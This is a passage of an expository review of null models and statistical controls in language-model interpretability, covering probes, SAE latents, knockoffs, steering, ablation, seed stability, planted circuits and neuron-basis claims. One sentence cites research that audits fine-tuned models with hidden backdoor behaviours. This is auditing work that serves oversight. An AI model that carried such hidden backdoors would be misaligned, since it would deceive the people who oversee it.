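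Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it could be achieving most of its accuracy by memorising words. They found that popular probes with a hidden layer had low selectivity and that linear probes were more selective. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first but much more selective.

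A single latent isn't trained on the labels, so it can't memorise them, but a researcher who picks the best of 73,728 latents has similar freedom to fit arbitrary labels. The equivalent control is to treat a random set of words as a concept, like the nonsense categories used to test claims about right angles, and search all the latents for its best match in the same way.

### Words matched for frequency and form

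Random sets of words differ from real categories in ways unrelated to meaning. Suppose a latent responds to 30 per cent of rare words and 2 per cent of common ones, and has no other preference. If 90 per cent of animal words are rare but only 20 per cent of other words are, the latent will respond to about 27 per cent of animal words and 8 per cent of the others. That gap would be larger than the gaps for shuffled labels and most random sets of words, so a researcher might call it an animal latent.

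He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used controls that rule out this explanation. They followed the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M, one for each token, through training. For each of 35 categories of meaning from the lexical database WordNet, they trained a probe to separate the category's tokens from all others. They compared its accuracy with three controls:

- a probe that received only surface properties, including each token's frequency, length, capitalisation and the length of its vector
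- probes for random tokens drawn from the same bins of these properties
- probes for the real tokens with the category labels shuffled within the bins

The last control works like Holmström and colleagues' shuffles within model families. It swaps a rare word's label only with that of another rare word, so every null sample keeps the association between animals and rarity.

The real probes' median accuracy rose from 0.50 before training to 0.87 at the end. Some categories were fairly easy to predict from surface properties alone early in training, so beating 0.50 would have been a poor test. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the real probes' accuracy on all 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of accuracy for both the matched words and the shuffled labels.

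At least one category probably passed because variants of the same word appeared in both the probes' training and test sets. "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens, and 37 per cent of the category tokens in the test sets had a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues kept variants of a word in the same set, the final median fell only to 0.84, but the category for relations, with 24 tokens from 14 words, never rose above 0.50. Random tokens rarely include several variants of one word, so the matched null lacked an advantage that the real category had. The researchers did not rerun the nulls with variants kept together.

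They made only 20 null samples of each kind per category, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a category reaches it only by scoring higher than all 20. One or two of 35 unrelated categories would do so by chance. That matters little when nearly all 35 pass, but a claim about one particular category would need many more samples. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 35 to correct for multiple tests would require at least 699. With only 20, the Benjamini–Hochberg result can also depend on a single category. At q = 0.05, 34 categories are significant if 34 of the 35 reach 1/21, but none are if only 33 do.

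The same nulls would work for an SAE latent, with the latent's activity in place of the probe, but the matching properties need some thought. Shuffling labels among capitalised words, for example, is another case of the Narcissus effect. Capital letters are part of what makes a word a proper name in English, so the shuffle leaves little of the contrast that a proper-name latent should detect.

### Knockoffs

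Suppose one latent detects the word "terrible" and another detects exclamation marks. Both may be more active in negative reviews, the second only because angry reviewers use exclamation marks along with the word "terrible". A researcher can find out which latents add information of their own by predicting the labels from all the latents together and comparing the weights.

Shuffled labels are not a valid null for those weights. *SeqMaestro* points out that they work only if no feature carries any signal. Shuffling the labels removes the effect of "terrible" as well, so it doesn't show what weight the exclamation latent would get by chance in data where "terrible" matters. Shuffling only the exclamation latent's values doesn't help either, because that breaks the latent's correlation with "terrible".

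Knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, are synthetic copies of the variables that avoid both problems. Each latent gets one copy. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the originals and copies unchanged, so the copy of the exclamation latent has to correlate with "terrible" as strongly as the original does. The copies must also carry no information about the labels beyond what the originals contain, which the researcher ensures by making them without looking at the labels. Model-X knockoffs, a later version, require the researcher to know the distribution of the variables (the X), but not how the outcome depends on them.

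The researcher fits one model to the originals and copies together and computes, for each latent,

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

If a latent adds nothing, swapping it with its copy makes no difference, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many useless ones have W at or above t. The researcher uses the smallest threshold t for which

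(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 latents are above the threshold and 3 are below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.10, so the researcher can accept the 40 at an FDR of 10 per cent. At that level, the method can't accept a set of fewer than 10 latents, because even with 9 above the threshold and none below its negative, the ratio is 1/9, which is more than 0.10.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 samples from film reviews and tested which of them helped predict whether a review was positive. With q = 0.10, the method selected 129 latents. Under the threshold rule, this means at most 11 latents scored as far below zero as the threshold was above it. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter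 of the 512 latents encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The FDR guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution, and these probably don't. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution matched to the latents' covariance. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was zero on 95 per cent of inputs, whereas a normal copy varies continuously and can be negative. Because the copy is so easy to distinguish from the original, a useless latent is no longer guaranteed an even chance of beating its copy. Enkhbayar describes the guarantee as free of normality assumptions in one place and as based on a Gaussian approximation in another. A researcher could measure the effect of the mismatch by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few known latents, and counting how many of the selected latents are false.

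The restriction to 512 latents is less of a problem for the guarantee, because Enkhbayar chose them without using the labels. But the test shows only that a latent adds information about the labels that the other 511 don't provide. It may do so only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 latents left out.

The method also doesn't show that the other three-quarters are noise. If two latents both detect "terrible", each adds little to the other, so the test may miss both. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading features, but useless latents get such values by chance, and the threshold rule relies on this.

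The supporting figures are weak too. The selected latents had an average W 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest, but they were selected for high W, and splitting pure noise in the same way gives a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on its training data. An unpenalised linear fit to 4,096 samples with 1,024 columns of random numbers would get about 72 per cent of random labels right, although Enkhbayar's penalty would lower this. All the results come from one random seed, and a new set of copies would produce a somewhat different list of latents. The 129 latents are reasonable candidates for further study, but the stated error rate of 10 per cent is unproven.

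### When steering contradicts a label

These tests all concern associations, and a latent can be strongly associated with a concept without doing what its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled one of Qwen's latents "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then added different amounts of the latent's direction to the model's activations while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?"

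| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the direction removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the direction simply produced them. At +500, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. This evidence is limited because the steering also damaged the text. Only 12 of 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

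A latent with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. Subtracting a moderate amount of its direction lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent. The wording stayed as varied as usual, and the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, which no one would have expected from the label.

### Scores that accept a wrong mapping

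*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), released in October, measured how often descriptive tests and interventions disagree. One experiment concerned linear maps that translate one model's activations into another's. The researchers accepted a map if either of two scores exceeded 0.5. The first was the share of variance the map explained on held-out text. The second was linear CKA, a common measure of similarity between two sets of activations:

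CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' mean-centered activations on the same inputs, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The map doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it can't change the score. Adding a random rotation to the map lowered the variance explained from 0.82 to −0.96, far worse than predicting the average, but CKA stayed at 0.61.

Across four pairs of Pythia models, the rule accepted 12 of 20 null maps. Variance explained alone would have accepted only 2, so most of the failure comes from using CKA for a claim it doesn't measure. CKA is better suited to the claim that two models treat the same inputs as similar. To test such claims, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shuffles how inputs are paired between the two models, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method across pairs of models.

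The researchers also tested the maps by changing the first model's activations at one token, translating the change with the map, and applying the translated change to the second model. With the real maps, the resulting changes in the two models' predictions had a typical correlation of 0.80. The correlation was about zero for the null maps, and the test rejected all 20 of them.

### Labels that pass, and what ablation supports

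The second experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used TopK SAEs on two layers of each of two Pythia models. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token C that had the highest enrichment:

enrichment = P(next token is C when the latent is active) / P(next token is C)

They accepted a label if its enrichment exceeded 4. In each layer they also scored four null features: a random direction, the direction of the most enriched latent with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16 null features, none of which scored above 1.2. The most enriched latents themselves scored between 137 and 187.

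These nulls may have been easy to reject because they were active so often. Enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The random, scrambled and noisy directions counted as active whenever the activation vector had any positive component along them. A direction that is active on half of all tokens can score at most 2, so it would fail whatever it represented. The test would be harder if each direction had a threshold that matched a real latent's firing rate, as suggested earlier for Yang and colleagues' random dictionary. The researchers write that their set of nulls "tests little". In an earlier run that used the current token as the label, one noisy copy passed with a score of 69.

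They then took the 150 most enriched latents from each layer and tested their labels on new text. They ablated each latent by subtracting its contribution, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They counted a label as supported if predictions worsened significantly more where the next token was C than elsewhere.

The researchers excluded 191 of the 600 latents because C was too rare in the new text, and another 4 because they had no suitable control. For 118 of the 191, C was the same token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared in only one article in the text used for labelling. The researchers matched each of the remaining 405 latents with three controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and activation sizes but different labels, then tested the controls on the original latent's C.

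Ablation supported 45 per cent of the labels, compared with 0.5 per cent for the matched controls. A positive control, described below, measured how sensitive the ablation test was.

| Model and layer | Labels supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
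| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% |

The matched controls are good evidence that enrichment carries some information about a latent's effects, but they are easy to beat. A latent with another label is probably inactive in most places where C comes next, so removing it changes little there. The researchers also counted a control as supported only if at least two of the three passed. With one control per latent, the rate was 2 per cent, about what their significance threshold allows by chance. A harder control would use latents that are active on the same tokens but have different labels.

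The other 55 per cent of labels are not necessarily wrong. As a positive control, the researchers ablated the direction that most directly raises the model's score for C, which should damage its predictions of C. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions. In layer 8 of the larger model, ablating them usually damaged predictions of C less than other predictions, so a negative result there is hard to interpret. In the smaller model alone, ablation supported 40 per cent of the labels and none of the matched controls. Some of the remaining latents may have had backups that took over when the researchers removed them, like the two nodes that each copy the input in Méloux and colleagues' example.

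The researchers fixed their main comparison and analysis plan before the first run with matched controls. That run supported 46 per cent of labels and 7 per cent of controls. After seeing this result, they made several changes, including a new definition of the label and a new way of ablating, but the percentage of labels supported stayed almost the same.

Activating latents where they were normally silent supported 65 per cent of the labels, although this test had no matched controls. Activation supported 100 of the 222 labels that ablation had not, and neither intervention supported 30 per cent of the 405 labels. Ablation tests whether the model relies on the latent to predict C, while activation tests whether the latent can make C more likely. A latent could fail both tests and still be a reliable sign that C is about to appear.

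## Where language models differ from brains and ecosystems

Researchers can remove a latent from a language model and then activate it in the same texts, but no ecologist could run the equivalent experiment on a pigeon. Language models also differ from brains and archipelagos in other ways. Some of these differences make null models less necessary, and others make them harder to build.

### More data than a p-value can use

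Researchers can collect far more data from a language model than from a brain or an ecosystem. Gotelli's table of finches had 17 species and 19 islands, and the electrodes in a monkey's motor cortex record a tiny fraction of its neurons. Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every activation on as much text as their computing budget allows. With that much data, a test will detect almost any departure from the null model, and some departure nearly always exists because no null model preserves every irrelevant property of the original.

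Suppose two latents are active on 10 and 12 per cent of tokens, and they share 0.5 per cent more tokens than they would if they were independent.

| Tokens of text | Shared tokens expected | Shared tokens observed | Standardised effect size | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12,000 | 12,060 | 0.6 | 1.005 |
| 100 million | 1,200,000 | 1,206,000 | 6.2 | 1.005 |
| 1 billion | 12,000,000 | 12,060,000 | 19.5 | 1.005 |

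With 100 million tokens, the p-value is already below one in a billion. The standardised effect size also grows with the amount of text, even though the relationship stays the same. For independent tokens it equals φ√N, where N is the number of tokens and φ is the phi coefficient, here about 0.0006. The ratio and the phi coefficient don't grow with N, so researchers should report one of those with a margin of error, and say beforehand how large a value would matter. The relationship here is negligible, with a 95 per cent interval for the ratio of about 1.003 to 1.007 at 100 million tokens.

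Ordinary pairs of latents can help set the threshold for a meaningful departure from the null. If pairs with similar firing rates and no apparent connection typically differ from the null by 5 per cent, the null is wrong by about that much, and an excess of 0.5 per cent is not evidence of a connection.

Some kinds of data are still scarce, though. Two latents that are each active on 1 token in 100,000 would share 1 token in 10 billion by chance, so even a billion tokens may contain no overlap. Models, training runs and distinct prompts can also be scarce. P-values remain useful in these cases, as they were in Holmström and colleagues' study of 21 models from five families.

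### Experiments in place of randomisation

In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2023) recommends artificial networks to neuroscientists because the networks are completely observable and controllable. Researchers can rarely manipulate an animal's neurons as precisely as they would like, so they often have to infer mechanisms from correlations. Lindsay suggests building the suspected neural change into a network that performs the same task, then checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the animal's does.

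In one study that Lindsay describes, mice and an artificial network both quickly learned a task that combined skills they already had. Ablating the artificial neurons that encoded expected reward slowed the network's learning, while ablating non-specific neurons did not. Lindsay acknowledges that results from such networks provide only indirect support for a mechanism in the brain. In language model research, however, the network itself is what researchers want to explain, so such results are direct evidence.

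This removes the need for some null models. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a component and keep everything else identical. If the output changes, the ablation caused the change, and no p-value is necessary. Ecologists, by contrast, had to argue from tables about whether competition kept Diamond's pigeons apart. As Rubinov explains in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, a test against a null can show that a feature is not redundant with what researchers already know, but it can't show causation the way a randomised trial can.

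Removing almost any component changes the output a little, so ablating one component doesn't show whether the effect is specific to it. To test that, the researcher has to compare the effect with that of ablating similar components, like the non-specific neurons in the network that Lindsay describes. If the researcher chose the component from thousands, the comparison also has to account for that selection.

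Ablation helps even less when two latents from the same SAE fire on the same tokens. Both are computed from the same activation vector, so neither can affect whether the other fires on that token, except through the competition that a TopK limit creates. They may fire together because the text often mentions both subjects, or because the model has learned to link them. Researchers can write texts that mention only one of the subjects, but a claim about how often the latents fire together in ordinary text is statistical and still needs a null model.

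### Interventions that mislead

A precise intervention can also lead to the wrong explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early video games and the first Apple computers. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says they chose the chip because people understand it at every level, unlike anything in biology.

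Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's behaviour and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need and the others don't. The experiment correctly identified which game depended on them but gave a misleading idea of their function, since a neuroscientist might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

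Steering vectors can mislead in a similar way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. One task was writing with negative sentiment, and a researcher who tried the vector only at the strength for that task would conclude that it represents negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks when used alone, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

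Comparing Hewitt's vector with random directions would probably not expose the problem, since the vector would beat them on whichever of the four tasks the researcher tried. Testing it at several strengths and on unrelated tasks would expose the problem. But Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for this behaviour, so they show that it is possible without showing that it is typical of vectors made in the usual ways. Hewitt replies that nobody has a clear definition of a "natural" vector that would exclude his, though he accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

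These cases, and the many latent labels that ablation failed to support, suggest that researchers still need null models even when they can intervene on a network. An intervention establishes that a change in the network produced a change in the output. To describe the component, a researcher also has to rule out other descriptions that predict the same result, and made-up tasks or mismatched labels show how easily a wrong description would have passed.

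### Retrained copies

A researcher can retrain an SAE from a new random seed, or at greater expense a whole language model, whereas an ecologist can't rerun the settlement of the Bismarck Archipelago to see whether the same pigeon species would again end up on different islands. The retrained copies form a reference distribution of real systems. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and another afterwards, and some latents no longer match. A comparison with random directions would show only that the two SAEs match better than chance. To find out how much of the mismatch comes from fine-tuning, the researcher needs a second SAE trained on the original model from a different seed.

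*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides the most detailed measurements of this kind. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and varied only the starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of about 0.14, so matches hardly ever happen by chance.

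On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These shares depended on the type of SAE.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
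| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The stability of latents therefore depends partly on the SAE's design. The ReLU version is the most reproducible but the worst at reconstruction, so the design with the most stable latents won't necessarily give the best account of the model. As training data for the main TopK design increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

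The unstable latents also seem less important. Masking them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than masking stable ones, even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rates. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about spelling, with the word "substring" appearing in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

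The researchers then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the latents could still get high auto-interpretability scores. Stability across seeds can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one when those scores can't.

The 52 per cent figure may be optimistic, because all the SAEs were trained on data in the same order. They were also all trained on activations from a single copy of GPT-2, so for a claim about what language models learn from text, the sample size is one, however many SAEs the researcher trains.

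Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They matched latents once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same reference latent at a cosine similarity above 0.7.

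| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether more data would change the latents. Loosely matched latents can also respond to different things. In one pair with cosines of about 0.5, the latent in the small-data SAE responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

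Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. SAEs that differed in both data and seed might share even fewer latents.

### Circuits planted in advance

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip because neuroscientists have no other way to check them. Even with a perfect recording, nobody could tell whether an analysis had explained the brain correctly. In Rubinov's summary, popular analyses of ideal data could not explain how the chip works. More data would not have helped, because the recording was already complete.

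A method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain, since engineers designed the chip and its parts are organised very differently. With language models, the test system can be closer to the real one. In transformers compiled with Tracr, like the two that Shi and colleagues tested, the correct circuit is known in advance. The 2024 benchmark InterpBench uses small transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit, so their weights are more like those of ordinary models.

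With a planted circuit, researchers can count errors directly. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, 20 of which form the circuit, and a search returns 25 edges, 18 of them correct. The search has missed 2 of the 20 real edges, a Type II error rate of 10 per cent, and wrongly included 7 of the other 980, a Type I error rate of 0.7 per cent. Despite the low Type I error rate, 7 of the 25 reported edges, or 28 per cent, are false.

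The same approach can test a null model. A researcher could build 100 transformers that lack a certain circuit and test each for it at the 0.05 level. If the test works properly, it should give about five false alarms, and it would give ten or more only about 3 per cent of the time. Ten or more would therefore be good evidence that the null is badly matched.

Trying a test on only a few planted circuits reveals little about its error rate. Both of the synthetic circuits that Shi and colleagues tried passed all their tests, but a test that wrongly rejected three-quarters of genuine circuits would still pass two out of two about 6 per cent of the time. Planted circuits can also be too tidy, because a compiled transformer has no partly learned behaviours or backup components unless someone adds them. Ecologists found with their artificial tables that a method does well on data that share its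 assumptions.

Planting known features can also help explain why a method fails. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide up a crowded plane in many ways that work about equally well. All 20 features were real, so it would have been wrong to dismiss every unstable latent as noise. This doesn't prove that the unstable latents in GPT-2 have the same cause.

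A compromise is to plant a behaviour in a full-sized model by fine-tuning it. Researchers then know what the model has learned to do but not which components do it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used models with hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, and found that examining individual neurons helped an auditor discover those behaviours. This kind of test measures whether a method leads to the right conclusion about behaviour in a model with the messy internals that ordinary training produces.

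### Units that the analysis creates

Diamond's pigeons and the neurons in a monkey's brain existed before anyone put them in a table, whereas the analysis itself creates the latents in an SAE. The dictionary size, the limit on active latents and the random seed all affect which latents make up the rows of the table.

The researcher's own settings help produce the latents' firing rates, which weakens a null that keeps those rates. The settings can also create patterns. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for French, and a larger one has separate latents for French news and French recipes that never fire on the same token. These two latents form a perfect checkerboard, which may be truly significant under a test with fixed totals even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers who claim avoidance should repeat the test with dictionaries of several sizes.

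### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers may not need latents. The MLP, a part of each transformer layer, contains units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds that multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Interpretability researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neuron.

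Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAEs do, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

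Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from a neuron expanding from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one treats as a single function.

Judgements of how many jobs a neuron has need a null model, because almost any two subjects have something in common and a judge who looks for a connection may find one. A researcher could mix the texts that most activate two neurons from the same layer, with similar firing rates, and ask the judge how many jobs this invented neuron has. If the judge saw one main job in 80 per cent of the mixtures, then seeing one in 90 per cent of real neurons would be consistent with only half of the real neurons having one job.

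Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone can know what each part of a model responds to without knowing how the parts work together.

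In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a password-cracking tool and to a question about a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The 1 per cent figure concerns single occasions, so neurons may still do different things at different times. Knowing how often a random direction appears to add two unrelated concepts would also help in interpreting the figure.

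In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay. They removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its average error in predicting tokens) rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge given a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison for a Colorado neuron, because few random passages have anything to do with Colorado. Passages about neighbouring states would be a better match.

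*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts for each token is hard to use, even if every neuron has a clear description.

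The reply also includes what amounts to a matched null. Neurons in an expert appear very selective on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. However, inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

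If the case for neurons holds up, using them will avoid some of the problems with latents. A neuron doesn't depend on the seed or size of an SAE, so frozen SAEs would no longer be needed as a control. The claim that neurons are special is about particular axes, so the obvious null is random directions in neuron activation space. Tigges and colleagues include baselines of this kind. Neurons in a random network would also be a useful comparison.

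The researcher would still shape the table by deciding when a neuron counts as active, since neurons are rarely exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If a researcher uses those cut-offs, each neuron's high and low poles are each active on 3 per cent of tokens by construction. All the row totals are then equal, so keeping them fixed no longer controls for real differences between neurons.

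Neurons also can't replace latents in every analysis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in MLP neurons but something like it in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary. If so, claims about features in the residual stream would still require SAEs or some other way to choose directions.

### No natural width for a shift

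Neuroscientists can use the precision of the patterns they are testing to choose how many milliseconds to shift spikes, but tokens have an order and no duration. Ten tokens may be a clause in an English novel, a single long word in another language, or one line of a program, and a different tokenizer would split the same text differently. A null that shifts latents by up to ten tokens may therefore preserve the topic in one document and destroy it in another. Distance also limits a transformer less than it limits a brain, because an attention head can read directly from any earlier position in its context.

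A researcher can try several widths and see how the result changes. Suppose that in a collection of documents, there are 200 cases where one latent is active exactly three tokens after another. The table gives two possible sets of average counts in the shifted surrogates.

| Largest shift | Average count if exact timing matters | Average count if shared passages matter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 90 | 190 |
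| 50 tokens | 85 | 120 |
| 500 tokens | 80 | 40 |

In the middle column, a small shift removes more than half of the matches, so those latents do tend to fire three tokens apart. In the last column, the count falls substantially only when the shifts are long enough to move activity out of the passage, so those latents tend to fire in the same passages, with little preference for a gap of three tokens. A test that used only a 500-token shift would make both columns look like strong evidence of precise timing.

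Trying several widths creates another search, so the researcher should either choose one in advance or include the choice of width in the null. Sentences and paragraphs may be better units than tokens. To test a claim about word order within sentences, for instance, the researcher can shift activity only within each sentence, which preserves the number of times each latent fires in it. This works for prose but not for text without sentences, such as tables or programs.
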